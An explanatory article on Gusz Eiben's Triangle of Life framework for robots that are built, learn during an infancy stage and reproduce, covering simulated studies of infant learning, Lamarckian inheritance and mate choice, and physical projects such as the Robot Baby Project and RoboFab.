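# The Triangle of Life: Gusz Eiben's framework for robots that are born, learn and reproduce

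## The proposal: a robot life cycle from conception to conception

The Triangle of Life is a conceptual framework for populations of physical robots that reproduce and evolve. It divides a robot's life into construction, a learning period and a working life in which it can have offspring, which then go through the same stages. The framework comes from *The Triangle of Life*, a paper that Eiben, Bredeche and five colleagues wrote for the European Conference on Artificial Life in September 2013. Gusz Eiben, the first author, is a professor of artificial intelligence at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam. He was among the first Europeans to work on evolutionary computing, a family of search methods modelled on natural evolution, and now mainly studies robots that reproduce, evolve and learn.

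### Evolution as a way to design robots

An engineer who designs a robot by evolution does not draw the robot. The engineer supplies a code that can describe many different robots, a way to score them, and a procedure for making new descriptions out of old ones. One such description is a genotype, which Nitschke and Eiben, in a later book chapter, compare to a specification sheet. The robot that results from it, simulated or physical, is the phenotype. A program typically starts with a population of random genotypes, turns each into a phenotype and measures its fitness, for instance the distance it covers in a minute. Selection then picks the parents, usually favouring high scorers. Recombination splices together code from two of them, mutation makes small random changes to the result, and the new genotypes replace some of the old ones. Over hundreds of rounds the scores tend to rise. (Two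 parents is a convention from biology. Eiben told the interviewer Emil Rijcken that in his own experiments the best number lay somewhere between two and ten, depending on the method of splicing.)

For about twenty years, researchers in evolutionary robotics applied this procedure mostly to the controller, the software that drives the robot, and ran it in a human-designed body. Alan Winfield, the co-author who presented the 2013 paper, said in Robohub's *The triangle of life* (2013) that he could count on one hand the projects that had evolved new physical bodies.

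One of them was the Golem project. In *Automatic design and manufacture of robotic lifeforms*, Lipson and Pollack (2000) evolved robots made of bars, motors that lengthen or shorten a bar, and artificial neurons that drive the motors. Evolution ran in a simulator for 300 to 600 generations, by mutation alone, from a population of 200 designs with no bars or neurons. Fitness was the distance a robot's centre of mass travelled during twelve cycles of its neural network. Lipson and Pollack then 3D-printed three of the winners and snapped in the motors. The first covered 38.4 centimetres, after a correction for its smaller scale, against 38.5 in simulation. The other two covered 22.5 and 23.4 centimetres, against 59.6 and 85.1 in simulation, because their limbs slipped on the floor.

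Eiben and colleagues describe the Golem robots as having neither sensing nor a controller. The robots did lack sensors, but each had a neural network that evolved together with its body and ran on a microcontroller in the printed machine. Their main criticism of Golem still holds, because evolution ended before printing began. If a printed robot slipped on the floor, later generations could not correct the fault. Lipson and Pollack recognized this limitation and wrote that the evolutionary process would eventually have to accept feedback from the live performance of its products.

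Other researchers had built machines that copy themselves. In *Self-reproducing machines*, Zykov, Mytilinaios and Adams (2005) demonstrated physical self-reproduction with a set of modular robot cubes. But perfect copies don't vary, so selection cannot act on them. Gross (2009) observed that several self-replicating assemblies did not change and therefore could not evolve. In a 2007 follow-up, Zykov's group used a genetic algorithm in a two-dimensional simulation to find shapes that replicated well. Eiben and colleagues note that self-reproduction was the goal of evolution in that work, not the means by which it proceeded.

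A third line of work, which *Evolution of Things* (2011) calls embodied evolution, came closer by evolving a real robot's controller while the robot operates. Controllers are kept or discarded according to how well they perform on the real robot. But only these programs on the robot's processor evolve, and its body does not change.

In the Triangle, building a robot is a step within evolution. A robot is born when a 3D printer produces it, and how well it then performs in the physical world affects which robots come next. Bodies and controllers both vary. There is no final generation from which a winner is chosen, and new robots are built for as long as there are raw materials and the construction facility can keep up. Eiben, Kernbach and Haasdijk had already called for evolution in many kinds of physical objects, including biochemical ones, in *Embodied Artificial Evolution* (2012). The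 2013 framework was the first detailed version for robots.

### Three moments and the stages between them

The triangle's corners mark moments in a robot's life, and its sides represent the periods between them. At conception, a new genotype becomes active and construction begins. At delivery, construction ends. At fertility, the robot becomes able to conceive offspring. Morphogenesis, which Eiben and colleagues called "Birth" in 2013, runs from conception to delivery. Infancy then lasts until fertility, when mature life begins, which leads to another conception. The framework deliberately starts and ends with conception. As Tomczak (2020) explains in *Learning Locomotion Skills in Evolvable Robots*, a life that runs from birth to death is not a cycle because nothing starts again at death.

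The framework's one firm assumption is that genotype and phenotype are separate, and that recombination and mutation act only on the genotype. A robot that loses a limb in an accident still passes on the genetic code for that limb. This separation also leaves room for a process of development between the code and the finished body, and the designer has a choice about that process.

With an explicit encoding, the genotype specifies the shape of the body. Construction has a target and stops when the robot matches it. With an implicit encoding, the genotype holds rules for growth and no picture of the result. Every module in a growing body might run the same rules, for example, and decide from the state of its neighbours whether to recruit another module, until the structure settles. The same genotype can then yield different bodies, depending on circumstances and chance. This gives evolution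 more room for shapes nobody planned, but it makes success harder to define, and Eiben and colleagues list several things to measure:

- how many distinct viable shapes evolution turns up in a given number of tries
- what share of purely random genotypes leads to a body that modules can actually build
- whether the rules can rebuild the body from an unusual starting point
- how quickly evolution can reach a particular target shape

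Infancy is the least obvious part of the scheme, since a robot could in principle start working and reproducing as soon as it is complete. One reason Eiben and colleagues give for a delay is that the inherited controller may not fit the new body. Even if each parent's controller suited its body, recombination shuffles the code, so a child could end up with four legs and a controller tuned for crawling like a caterpillar. As Eiben pointed out to Rijcken, human babies have the same kind of body as their parents, but a robot child may not, so the learning method has to work for any body the code can produce. The robot could learn under protected conditions, such as parental supervision or a "nursery" with plenty of energy. Lipson and Pollack had mentioned a similar "neonatal" stage thirteen years earlier but left it out to keep their experiment simple.

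The second reason for infancy is that modules, printing time and energy are scarce in a physical system. Infancy lets robots that barely function fail before they use these resources on offspring.

These two purposes conflict somewhat, because a grace period should protect slow learners, while a filter should remove them. The balance depends on the criterion for fertility, which Eiben and colleagues leave entirely to the user. It can be time since delivery, so that a robot only has to last long enough, or measured performance, such as speed, energy collected or a low number of collisions. Later versions tend to be stricter. For example, *Comparing lifetime learning methods for morphologically evolving robots* (van Diggelen, 2022) treats newborn robots as infertile until they successfully finish learning. A designer must also decide whether a child inherits the controller its parent started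 with or the one its parent learned. Eiben and colleagues mention the second option, called Lamarckian inheritance, as a possibility for learning to move.

The triangle closes when a mature robot conceives a child. The new genotype begins the child's own triangle, while the parent carries on and may conceive again. Each robot goes through the stages once and then stays mature until it breaks down or its time runs out, so the cycle repeats through the code passed from one robot to the next. Because real hardware always breaks down eventually, Eiben and colleagues count self-repair, along with reproduction, as essential to mature life. They expect self-repair to draw on the same abilities as morphogenesis, because a damaged robot will probably have to rebuild part of itself.

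### Clinics, dismantled parents and eggs

The hardest practical question in the scheme is how two robots might produce a third. Eiben and colleagues saw three feasible answers for robots made of many modules.

One way to produce the child is a birth clinic, a central facility that receives the parents' recombined genotype by radio and builds the child from a stock of free modules. Another is self-sacrifice, in which one parent takes itself apart and the child forms from its modules. Any leftover modules become available as raw material. If the parent had too few, the child takes some of these spares. Self-sacrifice needs no facility, but each birth removes one parent, so the population can't grow this way.

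Weel, Haasdijk and Eiben (2013), in *Body building*, developed the third option, which uses eggs. It runs as follows.

1. A module that belongs to no robot acts as an egg. It stays in one place and listens for genotypes for a set time, the egg lifetime.
2. Robots fertilise the egg by sending it their genotypes. Several robots may do so.
3. The egg selects two of the genotypes it has received, recombines them and mutates the result.
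4. The egg is now a seed. It starts to build the body that the new genotype specifies, recruiting other modules as it goes. If the body is still incomplete when the seed lifetime expires, the seed gives up.
5. A completed robot lives for the organism lifetime and then dies.

All this had happened only in simulation, in a simple, fast program called RoboRobo. The experiments showed that the three lifetimes interact and together affect how many robots the population contains, how stable that number is and how large the robots are on average. A likely reason is that eggs and bodies use the same modules, so long-lived robots leave fewer for the next generation. A short seed lifetime should also work against large bodies, which take longer to assemble, however well they would perform once complete.

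The choice between these options is partly a matter of taste. In Robohub's *Robot bodies and how to evolve them*, Winfield distinguishes an engineering approach, which needs a kind of evolution factory, from an artificial-life approach, in which "smart matter" mates and replicates without any infrastructure. The clinic belongs to the first approach and the egg to the second. The choice also affects control, and Eiben later rejected egg-laying robots on safety grounds.

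### Selection without a fitness function

In Golem, and in most evolutionary robotics, a programmer defines what counts as a good robot and the software selects accordingly. Eiben and colleagues wanted a system without such a definition, in which a robot passes on its code if it survives to maturity and mates successfully. Its fitness then depends on everything that affects survival and mating, including its health, what it has learned, the terrain, the other robots around it and luck. Selection is implicit, and in their view much closer to Darwin's natural selection than to selective breeding. Heinerman, Weel and colleagues (2014), in *A robotic ecosystem with evolvable minds and bodies*, later built such a system, with no central agency and no user-defined fitness function, though they too had to simulate it because they lacked the hardware.

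Even implicit selection can involve a standard that someone has written down, such as a minimum speed for fertility or a rule an egg uses to choose between genotypes. The framework also doesn't require selection to be implicit. Nitschke and Eiben allow mates to be chosen by the robots themselves or by an overseer, which may be an algorithm or a human breeder.

Implicit selection would produce robots that are good at surviving and mating, but not necessarily at anything else. This matters for the first of the two uses that Eiben and colleagues proposed, which was robots for places too unfamiliar or changeable for anyone to specify a suitable design in advance. Their example was exploring and mining asteroids, but a colony could thrive on an asteroid without mining it. Eiben's answer, in the interview with Rijcken, is that a colony on another planet would first evolve until it could survive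 there, and only then take up tasks such as building houses. He also acknowledged the advantage of the ordinary method, in which fitness equals performance at a task, so evolution yields robots that can do it.

The second use is scientific, and here the lack of a set task is appealing. Biologists can seldom run evolution as an experiment because, as *Evolutionary robotics* explains, it usually takes many generations of organisms that may live for years or decades. Robots would permit such experiments. Eiben and colleagues, however, hoped mainly to study "life as it could be" rather than to model biological evolution. The phrase comes from artificial-life research and refers to processes that share the principles of living things without their chemistry.

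None of this existed as a working whole in 2013. The paper's hardware examples came from Symbrion, a European project on modular robots, and Winfield called them fragments "not joined up in reality". In the same Robohub article, he stressed that conception, infancy and mating were metaphors, and that the artificial processes were at best a crude analogue of the biological ones. The framework specifies which parts a system needs and the order in which they have to work. It makes few predictions because so much of it is optional. If a population died out under one fertility criterion or method of reproduction, that would be evidence against that choice but not against the Triangle. Some of the framework's reasoning can be tested, especially the claim that newborn robots will often have controllers that do not suit their bodies and that a period of learning is worth the resources it takes. In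 *The Effects of Learning in Morphologically Evolving Robot Systems*, Luo, Stuurman and colleagues (2021) used simulation results of this kind to support their view that the Triangle is a system architecture with practical benefits as well as a theoretical concept.

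## Simulated experiments on infant learning and mate choice

The 2013 paper did not specify how long infancy should last or what a robot must do to become fertile. Eiben gave more definite answers in *Real-World Robot Evolution* in 2021. He described infancy as a learning loop that runs inside the evolutionary loop and ends with an examination.

1. Selection picks parents from the fertile adults. Recombination and mutation then produce a new genotype, with one segment for the body and another for the controller.
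2. A production facility builds the body and installs the inherited controller.
3. The newborn robot tries a changed controller in the same body and receives a score. The learning method uses the scores so far to propose another controller, and the loop repeats until the robot has used up its trials.
4. An examination tests the robot with its learned controller and calculates its fitness.
5. If the robot passes, it becomes a fertile adult. If it fails, the system removes it.

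Step 3 works with any method that can search through possible controllers, including a second evolutionary algorithm. Robots need to learn only the skills that depend on their bodies, such as walking, avoiding obstacles and grasping objects. Image processing works the same way in every body, so a designer can install it in advance.

The examination moves the Triangle away from the implicit selection that Eiben and his co-authors favoured in 2013, because someone has to choose what it measures and set the pass mark. But it gives the designer some assurance that adult robots can do something useful, which survival and mating alone don't provide.

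Eiben considers a learning stage optional in simulation but necessary for real robots, because building a body takes much longer than installing software. His rough estimate assumes 12 hours to build a robot, 10 seconds to install a new controller and one minute for a test, so building and testing one robot takes as long as about 618 controller trials. One facility would need about 501 days to build and test 1,000 new robots, while installing and testing 1,000 new controllers in an existing robot would take about 19 hours.

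However, the estimate compares a thousand bodies with one, whereas in an evolving population every newborn robot has to learn. A robot that tries 1,000 controllers spends 19 hours in infancy after 12 hours in construction. Learning saves time overall only if it lets evolution reach the same performance with far fewer robots.

### The main test

Luo and colleagues tested the effect of learning in a simulator. Their robots had to move towards a target on an endless flat plane. Each body consisted of a core, plain bricks and motorised hinges, and its construction stopped after ten modules. Every hinge had a pair of artificial neurons, x and y, whose activity followed two equations:

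dx/dt = wy and dy/dt = −wx

Such a pair produces a regular wave that swings the hinge back and forth, and the weight w sets the speed. Other weights connect neighbouring hinges. A robot learns by searching for weights that move its body towards the target. Weights that worked for a parent may work poorly for a child with more hinges or a different arrangement of them.

The search method has to work for any such body. van Diggelen had compared three methods on 20 differently shaped robots, with 300 trials per run and 30 runs per robot, and all three found good controllers for every body. Differential evolution did best, so Luo and colleagues chose an improved version of it. It makes new controllers by adding the differences between existing ones.

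They then ran two versions of evolution. In the first, a robot's fitness was its performance straight after birth, using its inherited controller. In the second, the robot started learning from its inherited controller, and its fitness was its performance after learning. A robot could not reproduce or be removed from the population until it had finished learning.

Learning greatly improved performance, and robots reached a given level in fewer generations. The two versions also produced different bodies, even though learning changes only controllers. This is probably because some bodies perform poorly with an inherited controller but well with a learned one, so learning changes which bodies survive selection. The "learning delta", the difference between a robot's performance before and after learning, grew over the generations, and Luo and colleagues concluded that evolution was producing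 better learners. Karine Miras and colleagues had found both effects in 2020, in robots with the simpler task of learning to walk.

### Whether the comparison is fair

Learning multiplies the number of tests. Van Diggelen gives the example of 100 generations of 100 robots, which need 10,000 tests without learning. If each newborn can try 1,000 controllers, the total rises to 10 million. Comparing the two versions after the same number of generations therefore gives the one with learning many more chances to find a good controller.

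de Bruin, Glette and Ellefsen (2025), in *Generational Replacement and Learning for High-Performing and Diverse Populations in Evolvable Robots*, counted both ways. Their simulated robots had 30 seconds to get as far forward as possible over rough ground. Each generation brought 200 new robots, which tested either one controller each or 30, and every set-up ran twelve times. After 166 generations the best robots averaged 12.77 with learning and 8.81 without. But at an equal number of tests the difference was not statistically significant. Evolution without learning caught up after 500,000 tests, which took it 2,500 generations. de Bruin and colleagues also cite Luo's experiment as a case in which learning had no clear advantage per test.

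In a simulator, it makes sense to compare experiments by the number of tests, because tests take up computing time and creating bodies takes almost none. Physical robots take much longer to build than to test. By Eiben's figures, trying 30 controllers instead of one adds 34 minutes to a 12-hour build, so the total time depends almost entirely on the number of robots. Repeating these experiments with physical robots is also far from practical. At the same rates, a single facility would need about 48 years to build and train the robots in 166 generations with learning, and more than 680 years for 2,500 generations without it.

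Learning only at the end may give much of the benefit with far fewer tests. de Bruin and colleagues took the robots that had evolved for 166 generations without learning and gave each of them 500 learning trials. The best score rose from 8.81 to 11.10, which closed more than half of the gap. With their settings, this takes about 133,000 tests, against nearly a million for learning in every generation. A late learning phase would suit a breeding programme that ends with a finished design, but not the population Eiben has in mind for another planet, where evolution never ends and every generation has to work.

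### Slow learners and early examinations

The growing learning delta resembles a better-known result from 2021, when Agrim Gupta and colleagues found that evolving bodies learned faster and faster over the generations. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the Evolutionary Dynamics of Robot Morphology via Adaptive Control Learning*, argue that this trend appears because researchers stop the learning too early. They describe a body's learning curve with the formula

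performance = A · tanh(αC / C*)

Here C is the amount of training and C* is the amount at which learning levels off, set at 3,000 rounds. A is the ceiling, the best performance the body can reach, and α is the speed at which it gets there. A robot with a ceiling of 10 and a speed of 3 would score 7.6 after 1,000 rounds and 10.0 after 3,000. One with a ceiling of 14 and a speed of 1.5 would score 6.5 and then 12.7. A test after 1,000 rounds would therefore favour the robot with the lower ceiling.

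Song and colleagues found that this matters in practice for simulated soft robots made of up to 25 square blocks, some of which could expand and contract. Among 250 high-performing bodies, learning speed and ceiling were practically unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.05. Average learning speed rose clearly over the generations when training stopped after 200 rounds, but stayed level when it lasted 3,000.

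This doesn't refute Luo's finding. The learning delta measures how much a robot gains from learning, and it would increase if robots either learned faster or could reach a higher level of performance. But Luo's robots also had a fixed number of trials, so part of the growth could come from selection for robots that improve quickly at the start.

In the Triangle, a strict examination after a short infancy would therefore remove some of the best bodies. A long infancy for every robot takes a lot of computation, so Song and colleagues let its length vary. Their program extends training whenever the likely survivors learn much faster than the average robot. It needed an average of 584 to 1,064 rounds per robot, depending on the task, to perform about as well as full training. In two of the three tasks, though, training longer under a stricter stopping rule led to less variety among the good bodies.

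Nick Cheney and colleagues had already proposed a different way to protect promising newcomers from rivals that have had longer to adapt. In their method, as Eiben describes it, a robot with a new body gets a period in which mutation adjusts only its controller. During that time the program can't remove the robot from the population, but the robot can have offspring. Infants in the Triangle can't have offspring, which protects the population from the genes of unproven newcomers.

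The better choice depends on which mistake does more harm. If each birth takes 12 hours, letting an unproven robot reproduce risks wasting a lot of time. If a population tends to settle on a few body plans too soon, losing an unusual newcomer could be worse. Eiben wrote in 2021 that a direct comparison was under way. The 2022 version of Luo's paper describes the contrast again, but its experiments only compare learning with no learning.

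The experiment by de Bruin and colleagues partly addresses the question. In half of their set-ups, the 200 offspring replaced all their parents, so no established robot could push out a newcomer. These populations stayed more varied but performed somewhat worse. With learning, their best robots averaged 11.81 after 166 generations, against 12.77 when the best of the parents and offspring survived. The experiment did not test Cheney's method, because no robot could reproduce before it had finished learning.

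### Passing on what a parent has learned

Infancy could be shorter if newborns started with better controllers. Under Darwinian inheritance, a child receives the controller settings its parent was born with, apart from mutations. Under Lamarckian inheritance, it receives the settings its parent learned, which for robots only requires copying data. The name refers to the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who thought that organisms pass on traits they acquire during life.

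de Bruin, Glette and Ellefsen (2026), in *Lamarckian Inheritance in Dynamic Environments*, summarise two studies by Luo and others that favour the Lamarckian method. *Enhancing robot evolution through Lamarckian principles* (2023) found that it helped offspring adapt. A 2025 study found that populations also adjusted faster when the ground changed from flat to rugged. Older work outside robotics had suggested the opposite for changing environments, since a parent's lessons may be out of date by the time its child needs them.

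To explain the conflict, de Bruin and colleagues evolved populations of 100 soft robots for 100 generations, with 50 learning trials per robot and 20 runs of each set-up. On rugged ground, Lamarckian inheritance did better however much the terrain changed between generations. When they moved the robots to flat ground and reversed the required direction of travel every generation, Darwinian inheritance did better, probably because Lamarckian children started out with controllers that moved them the wrong way. Lamarckian inheritance did better again when the robots got a sensor that indicated the right direction. It did worse only when changes required conflicting behaviour and the robots could not predict them.

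In the experiments with reversing directions, newborns with Darwinian inheritance scored around zero before learning. This fits Eiben's view that an inherited controller needs adjusting before a robot can use it. The result doesn't show that shuffled genes were the cause, because each child had only one parent.

Robots can learn from others besides their parents. In *Social Learning Strategies for Evolved Virtual Soft Robots* (de Bruin, Glette and colleagues, 2026), newborns used the first eight of their 50 trials to try controllers from robots of the previous generation. The teachers were the parent, the best robots, the robots with the most similar bodies or robots picked at random. Every strategy except learning from a single random robot did significantly better than individual learning on at least three of four tasks. Teachers with similar bodies had no advantage over the best performers.

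Social learning mainly helped the robots learn faster. When de Bruin and colleagues gave the evolved bodies 500 trials to learn again from scratch, the differences between the strategies largely disappeared. Social learning had produced better controllers within a short infancy, but it had not produced bodies capable of performing better.

### Robots that choose their own mates

In all these experiments a central program chose the parents. Eiben suggests that robots on a remote planet could choose their own mates. The environment would eliminate robots that can't function there, and a programmed "basic instinct" would make the rest prefer partners that perform their task well. This preference could keep a colony sent to mine an asteroid from thriving there without doing any mining, provided that robots can judge one another's work.

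There is much less evidence on mate choice than on learning. The 2014 ecosystem by Heinerman and colleagues, in which simulated robots reproduced without central selection, was a proof of concept. It used a detailed physics simulator and robots modelled on Roombots, an existing modular platform. *Revolve* (Hupkes, 2016) reports that the simulation ran at about 11 per cent of real-time speed, so one hour of robot life took about nine hours to compute. The software also limited the number of robots and was unexpectedly unstable. These problems made it hard to find out whether the robots' own choices improve later generations. In 2016 Hupkes knew of no other published result from an artificial ecosystem based on the Triangle.

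Hupkes wrote Revolve, a faster simulator that Luo's group later used, and compared two ways of evaluating robots. The conventional method tests robots one at a time and gives each a single score. The other evaluates robots throughout their lives in a shared population, where their performance changes over time. The two methods led to different evolutionary dynamics. In a shared population, a robot's value as a mate would depend partly on when it met its partner.

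An experiment by Nicolas Bredeche and colleagues, which Hupkes describes, gives some support for selection through encounters. Small wheeled robots could pass on the genotypes of their controllers only to robots within 25 centimetres. Controllers that made robots move fast and avoid getting stuck became common because those robots met more others, even though nobody rewarded speed. However, the robots' bodies did not evolve, and no robot built another.

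### What a simulator leaves out

Roboticists call the difference between simulated and real performance the reality gap. The Golem robots moved more slowly in reality than in simulation because their limbs slipped on the floor. The gap is not always so damaging. In *Learning Locomotion Skills in Evolvable Robots*, Lan and colleagues (2020) used simulation to find controllers for three modular robots, and the physical robots then approached fixed targets and followed moving ones.

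Simulated evolution skips much of the work of producing working robots. The program used by Luo and colleagues, for example, leaves out any new module that would overlap an existing one. A real facility has to print overhanging parts and position its robot arms to attach components. Eiben proposes checking each genotype before construction and rejecting those that the facility can't build or that lack essentials such as a battery. This saves materials but also changes which bodies evolution can produce.

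Learning also takes longer on hardware. Lan and colleagues needed about an hour of computing for 1,500 simulated trials of 60 seconds each. On a real robot, the trials alone would last 25 hours, and they expected the whole process to take several days. Someone would have to reposition the robot between tests, charge its batteries and deal with breakdowns. Eiben's estimate of 70 seconds per trial doesn't include this work, so learning on hardware would probably take more than twice as long as he assumed.

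Eiben proposes evolving real and simulated robots together as one species, to reduce the reality gap while keeping the speed of simulation. They would share a genetic code, so a physical robot could have a child with a simulated one, and the child could be physical, simulated or both. Simulation would find promising designs quickly, while results from the physical robots would influence the shared gene pool and help correct the simulator.

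## Physical robots: how much of the cycle has been built

A gene pool shared between real and simulated robots requires real robots that can reproduce. In 2013 the closest thing to suitable hardware came from Symbrion, which had started in 2008. Its robots were small mobile modules of three types. They moved separately as a swarm, but could dock to form a larger body when they had to get past an obstacle or reach a power point, and then separate again.

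Eiben and colleagues presented this docking as a form of birth. Any module could start a body by choosing one of several body plans stored in its memory and broadcasting an infrared call for a module of the right type. Modules within 150 centimetres could tell roughly where the call came from, and a beacon guided them over the last 15 centimetres. Each new module received the plan, worked out its position in it and called for more modules if the plan required them. The completed body lay flat on the floor and then lifted itself into a three-dimensional shape.

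Learning was less advanced. In early trials, a three-module body tried to move by bending its hinges, and the proper experiments were still under way. The project also had a self-repair method, not yet published, that let a body partly take itself apart, discard a failed module and reassemble. Reproduction by eggs existed only in a simulator.

Eiben and colleagues nevertheless wrote that many components of the Triangle already worked in hardware or were very close to doing so. Four years later, *Real-World Evolution of Robot Morphologies* (Jelisavcic, De Carlo and colleagues, 2017), which Eiben co-wrote, was less optimistic. It described Symbrion's bodies as temporary structures that could not reproduce, and said only the controllers could evolve. The two accounts are compatible, because Symbrion's modules could assemble a body, but they used a plan stored in memory rather than one produced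 by combining parents' genotypes. Winfield, who had helped to develop the docking method, wrote on Robohub in January 2015 that the attempt to create evolving "smart matter" had "met with only limited success".

### Ten generations from a robot arm

Later projects mostly gave up on self-assembling modules and had a person or a machine build each robot. Building by hand severely limits the number of generations. John Long's group used swimming robot fish to study how vertebrae evolved. Each generation took days or weeks to make, so the group could run only a few experiments of a few generations each.

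In 2015 Brodbeck, Hauser and Iida used a robot arm instead. The arm picked up cubes, some of them motorised, turned them and glued them together. The genotype was an ordered list of building operations for the arm. An overhead camera then measured how far the robot travelled in a fixed time, and a program on a desktop computer used the results to choose parents. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Mother Robots Build Children Robots to Experiment With Artificial Evolution*, the group ran five experiments, each with ten generations of ten robots. Most children were mutated copies of a single parent. The others combined the first few genes of one successful robot with the last few of another.

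Performance improved over the generations. Unlike in the Golem project, a design that worked badly on a real floor was less likely to leave descendants, so this was evolution of physical bodies in the full sense. But it covered only part of the Triangle. The robots had no sensors, an external computer controlled them, and they did not learn after construction. The arm built and tested them one at a time, so no robot met a possible mate. In some of the experiments, people had to help build the robots.

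### The Robot Baby Project

Eiben's group at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam took the opposite approach and tried to run every stage of the Triangle once, in the simplest possible form. *A Novel Approach to Evolutionary Robotics* (Jelisavcic, Haasdijk and Eiben, 2016) reported that two physical robots had mated. Their child was still only a body plan, and the 2017 paper describes how the group built it.

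The parents were a blue "spider" and a green "gecko", both designed by people. The group built each one by attaching 3D-printed bricks and motorised hinges to a core that held a small computer and a battery. Printing one block took three hours, and making a whole robot took about a day. Someone had to thread the motor cables through the body, straighten each hinge and screw it into place.

The robots lived in a carpeted rectangle of 2.2 by 3.0 metres with a wooden border. They started with random controllers and had to learn to walk. Each controller had one repeating curve per hinge, which set the hinge's angle over time. The learning program altered the curves, tried each version for 30 seconds and used the best results so far to produce the next version. A camera 2.5 metres above the floor tracked a marker on the robot to measure how far it had moved.

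The group tested this method five times on each robot in a smaller arena. After 30 trials, which took 20 to 30 minutes, the robots could walk well enough to cross it. An average of 1.5 motors broke in each run. The robots performed much worse than in simulation, which Jelisavcic and colleagues attribute to the broken motors, the weight of the core and the limited space.

Two red lights in a corner of the habitat marked the mating area. The robots began far away from it, so they could reach it only if they had learned to walk. Once a robot's light sensor registered 85 per cent of its maximum, the robot counted as fertile and the exchange could begin:

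1. The robot broadcast a message over the wireless network that it was available.
2. On receiving such a message from another robot, it replied with that robot's identity number.
3. When each robot had received its own number, both sent their genotypes to a server.
4. The server swapped randomly chosen branches of the two body plans and could add a mutation.

The robots could not see each other and accepted any partner that answered.

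The child's genotype specified a white core, twelve green modules and three blue ones. The child was essentially a gecko with an extra hinge and part of a spider at the end of one limb. The group printed the parts and assembled them by hand, which completed the cycle.

This was reproduction, because the new robot's design came from two parents and differed from both. Evolution also requires some variants to leave more descendants than others, which was impossible here. Each robot had only one possible mate, both parents passed the fertility test, and the child had no competitors. If the gecko had failed to learn to walk, the spider would have had no child either. Jelisavcic and colleagues accept this and call the cycle "the basic unit to be repeated for evolution".

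The experiment also does not test one of the main arguments for infancy, that recombination gives newborns controllers that don't suit their bodies. These robots inherited only their bodies and started with random controllers, so they would have had to learn to walk even if their bodies had been identical to their parents'.

Jelisavcic and colleagues thought a real evolving population was feasible and that the remaining limitations were mainly practical. If they printed parts in advance, they expected to produce at least six robots a day and 100 in a month. No more than 40 would exist at once, in an arena of about 80 square metres.

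### EvoSphere and the Robot Fabricator

The habitat was a reduced version of what Eiben calls an EvoSphere, a robot environment with a separate part for each stage of the Triangle:

- The **Robot Fabricator** turns new genotypes into physical robots.
- The **training facility** is where newborns learn, with feedback from a camera system, a person or both.
- The **arena** represents the world in which adult robots have to survive, work and find mates.

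In the Robot Baby Project, one carpet was both the training facility and the arena, and people did most of the fabricator's work. An EvoSphere always has a fabricator, partly for safety, although the Triangle doesn't require one.

The Autonomous Robot Evolution project, a collaboration between four universities in Britain and the Netherlands, set out to build a complete EvoSphere. In Robohub's *Autonomous robot evolution from cradle to grave*, Winfield described the plan to print robots, train them in a nursery, test them in a mock nuclear plant and combine the genomes of the fittest to produce the next generation.

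The fabricator, RoboFab, prints a body in one piece. A robot arm then inserts a "head" and attaches wheels, joints and sensors from a store of ready-made parts, while a rotating fixture holds the body. Evolution can therefore produce robots with legs, wheels or both, in shapes that can't be built from a kit of cubes.

Before printing anything, the project runs the kind of genotype check that Eiben recommends. A genotype is "manufacturable" if RoboFab can build the body, and "viable" if the finished robot could operate at all. Viability also applies to simulated robots. Manufacturability depends on the equipment, so a different gripper or printer could make new bodies available to evolution. A simulated population meant to supply designs for construction needs both checks, or it may evolve for many generations toward robots that nobody can build.

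*Towards a Unified Framework for Software-Hardware Integration in Evolutionary Robotics* (Buchanan, Le Goff and colleagues, 2024) reports how long RoboFab takes to build a robot. Printing a body took 4 hours and 3 minutes on average, letting the printer cool and removing the body took about 25 minutes more, and attaching the parts took 3 to 6 minutes. The total, roughly four and a half hours, is far below the 12 hours Eiben assumed in 2021. However, a laboratory would probably run the machine only during working hours and make about ten robots a week. At that rate, 1,000 robots would take 23 months, longer than Eiben's estimate of 501 days. Two fabricators with three printers each could make them in four months.

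These figures hold only if nothing goes wrong, and only 11 of 20 assemblies succeeded. The arm works without a camera and reaches for where each part should be. Four assemblies failed because the gripper didn't pick up a part properly, usually because a person had placed it slightly out of position. Three failed because a cable didn't connect, one because of the fixture and one because of a communication fault. A single mistake can spoil all the later steps, so someone has to watch the machine.

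Simpler bodies are easier to build. Brodbeck's group reported that 95 per cent of its assemblies succeeded. Another system, by Moreno and Faiña, uses modules that snap together with magnets and carry tags, so the arm can locate them with its camera and correct errors. Free-form printed bodies have no such tags, and Buchanan and colleagues expect the method to be difficult to adapt to them.

### Four generations through a simulator

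The project also ran an experiment that alternated between simulated and physical evolution. Each round had four steps.

1. Ten separate simulations each produced 50 robots.
2. A selection procedure chose five of the 500 for their performance and the novelty of their bodies. The project then built them.
3. Each physical robot was tested ten times with its simulated controller. It then tried 80 random variations of that controller. The best one ran ten more times, and the average result was the robot's fitness.
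4. The project ranked the five robots by fitness and by how much their bodies would vary under mutation. Mutated copies of the best robot started four of the next ten simulations. The second-best started three, the third two and the fourth one.

The robots had to visit as many of an arena's 64 floor tiles as possible. The arena was about two metres across, and barriers divided it into a cross shape. The project completed four rounds and evolved 20 physical robots.

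With their simulated controllers, the robots of the second physical generation did significantly better than those of the first, but the third generation did worse again. Buchanan and colleagues suggest that simulation may have moved towards designs that transferred badly to hardware. They also compared the best robots from each generation with each other, then the second-best, and so on, and saw an upward trend at every rank. But a single experiment with five robots per generation is weak evidence of progress, and they say the trend needs confirmation with more generations and a different task.

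In this experiment, physical tests affected which designs came next over several generations, and the robots had a short learning period. Mature life was missing, since the robots did not live together or choose mates, and each new simulated population started from mutated copies of one parent. The plan was to interbreed physical and simulated robots, but the experiment only moved genotypes back and forth between simulation and the physical world.

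Tests of six of the evolved robots give some physical evidence for infant learning. In simulation, all six visited between 14 and 18 tiles. In the real arena, with the same controllers, wheeled robots often got stuck at the edges of tiles, and robots with legs did better on average. Every robot improved after trying 100 variations of its controller, and the wheeled ones appeared to gain the most. Selection would therefore probably favour legs if it happened before learning and wheels if it happened after.

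This matches Luo's simulated result that learning changes which bodies survive, although six robots are too few to establish the effect. It also suggests a reason for infancy besides mismatched genes. A simulator's errors affect each body differently, so each newborn has to correct its own controller on real ground.

### Eiben's forecast

In July 2021, Eiben knew of two working fabricators, one in Cambridge and one in Bristol, and no working training facility. He expected to see both kinds of facility integrated with an arena within five to ten years. Nitschke and Eiben wrote in *From R.U.R. to Robot Evolution* that, as of 2022, real robots did not seem able to reproduce and evolve. They expected technology for printing motors, processors and sensors to arrive in the coming decade, which would remove much of the assembly work.

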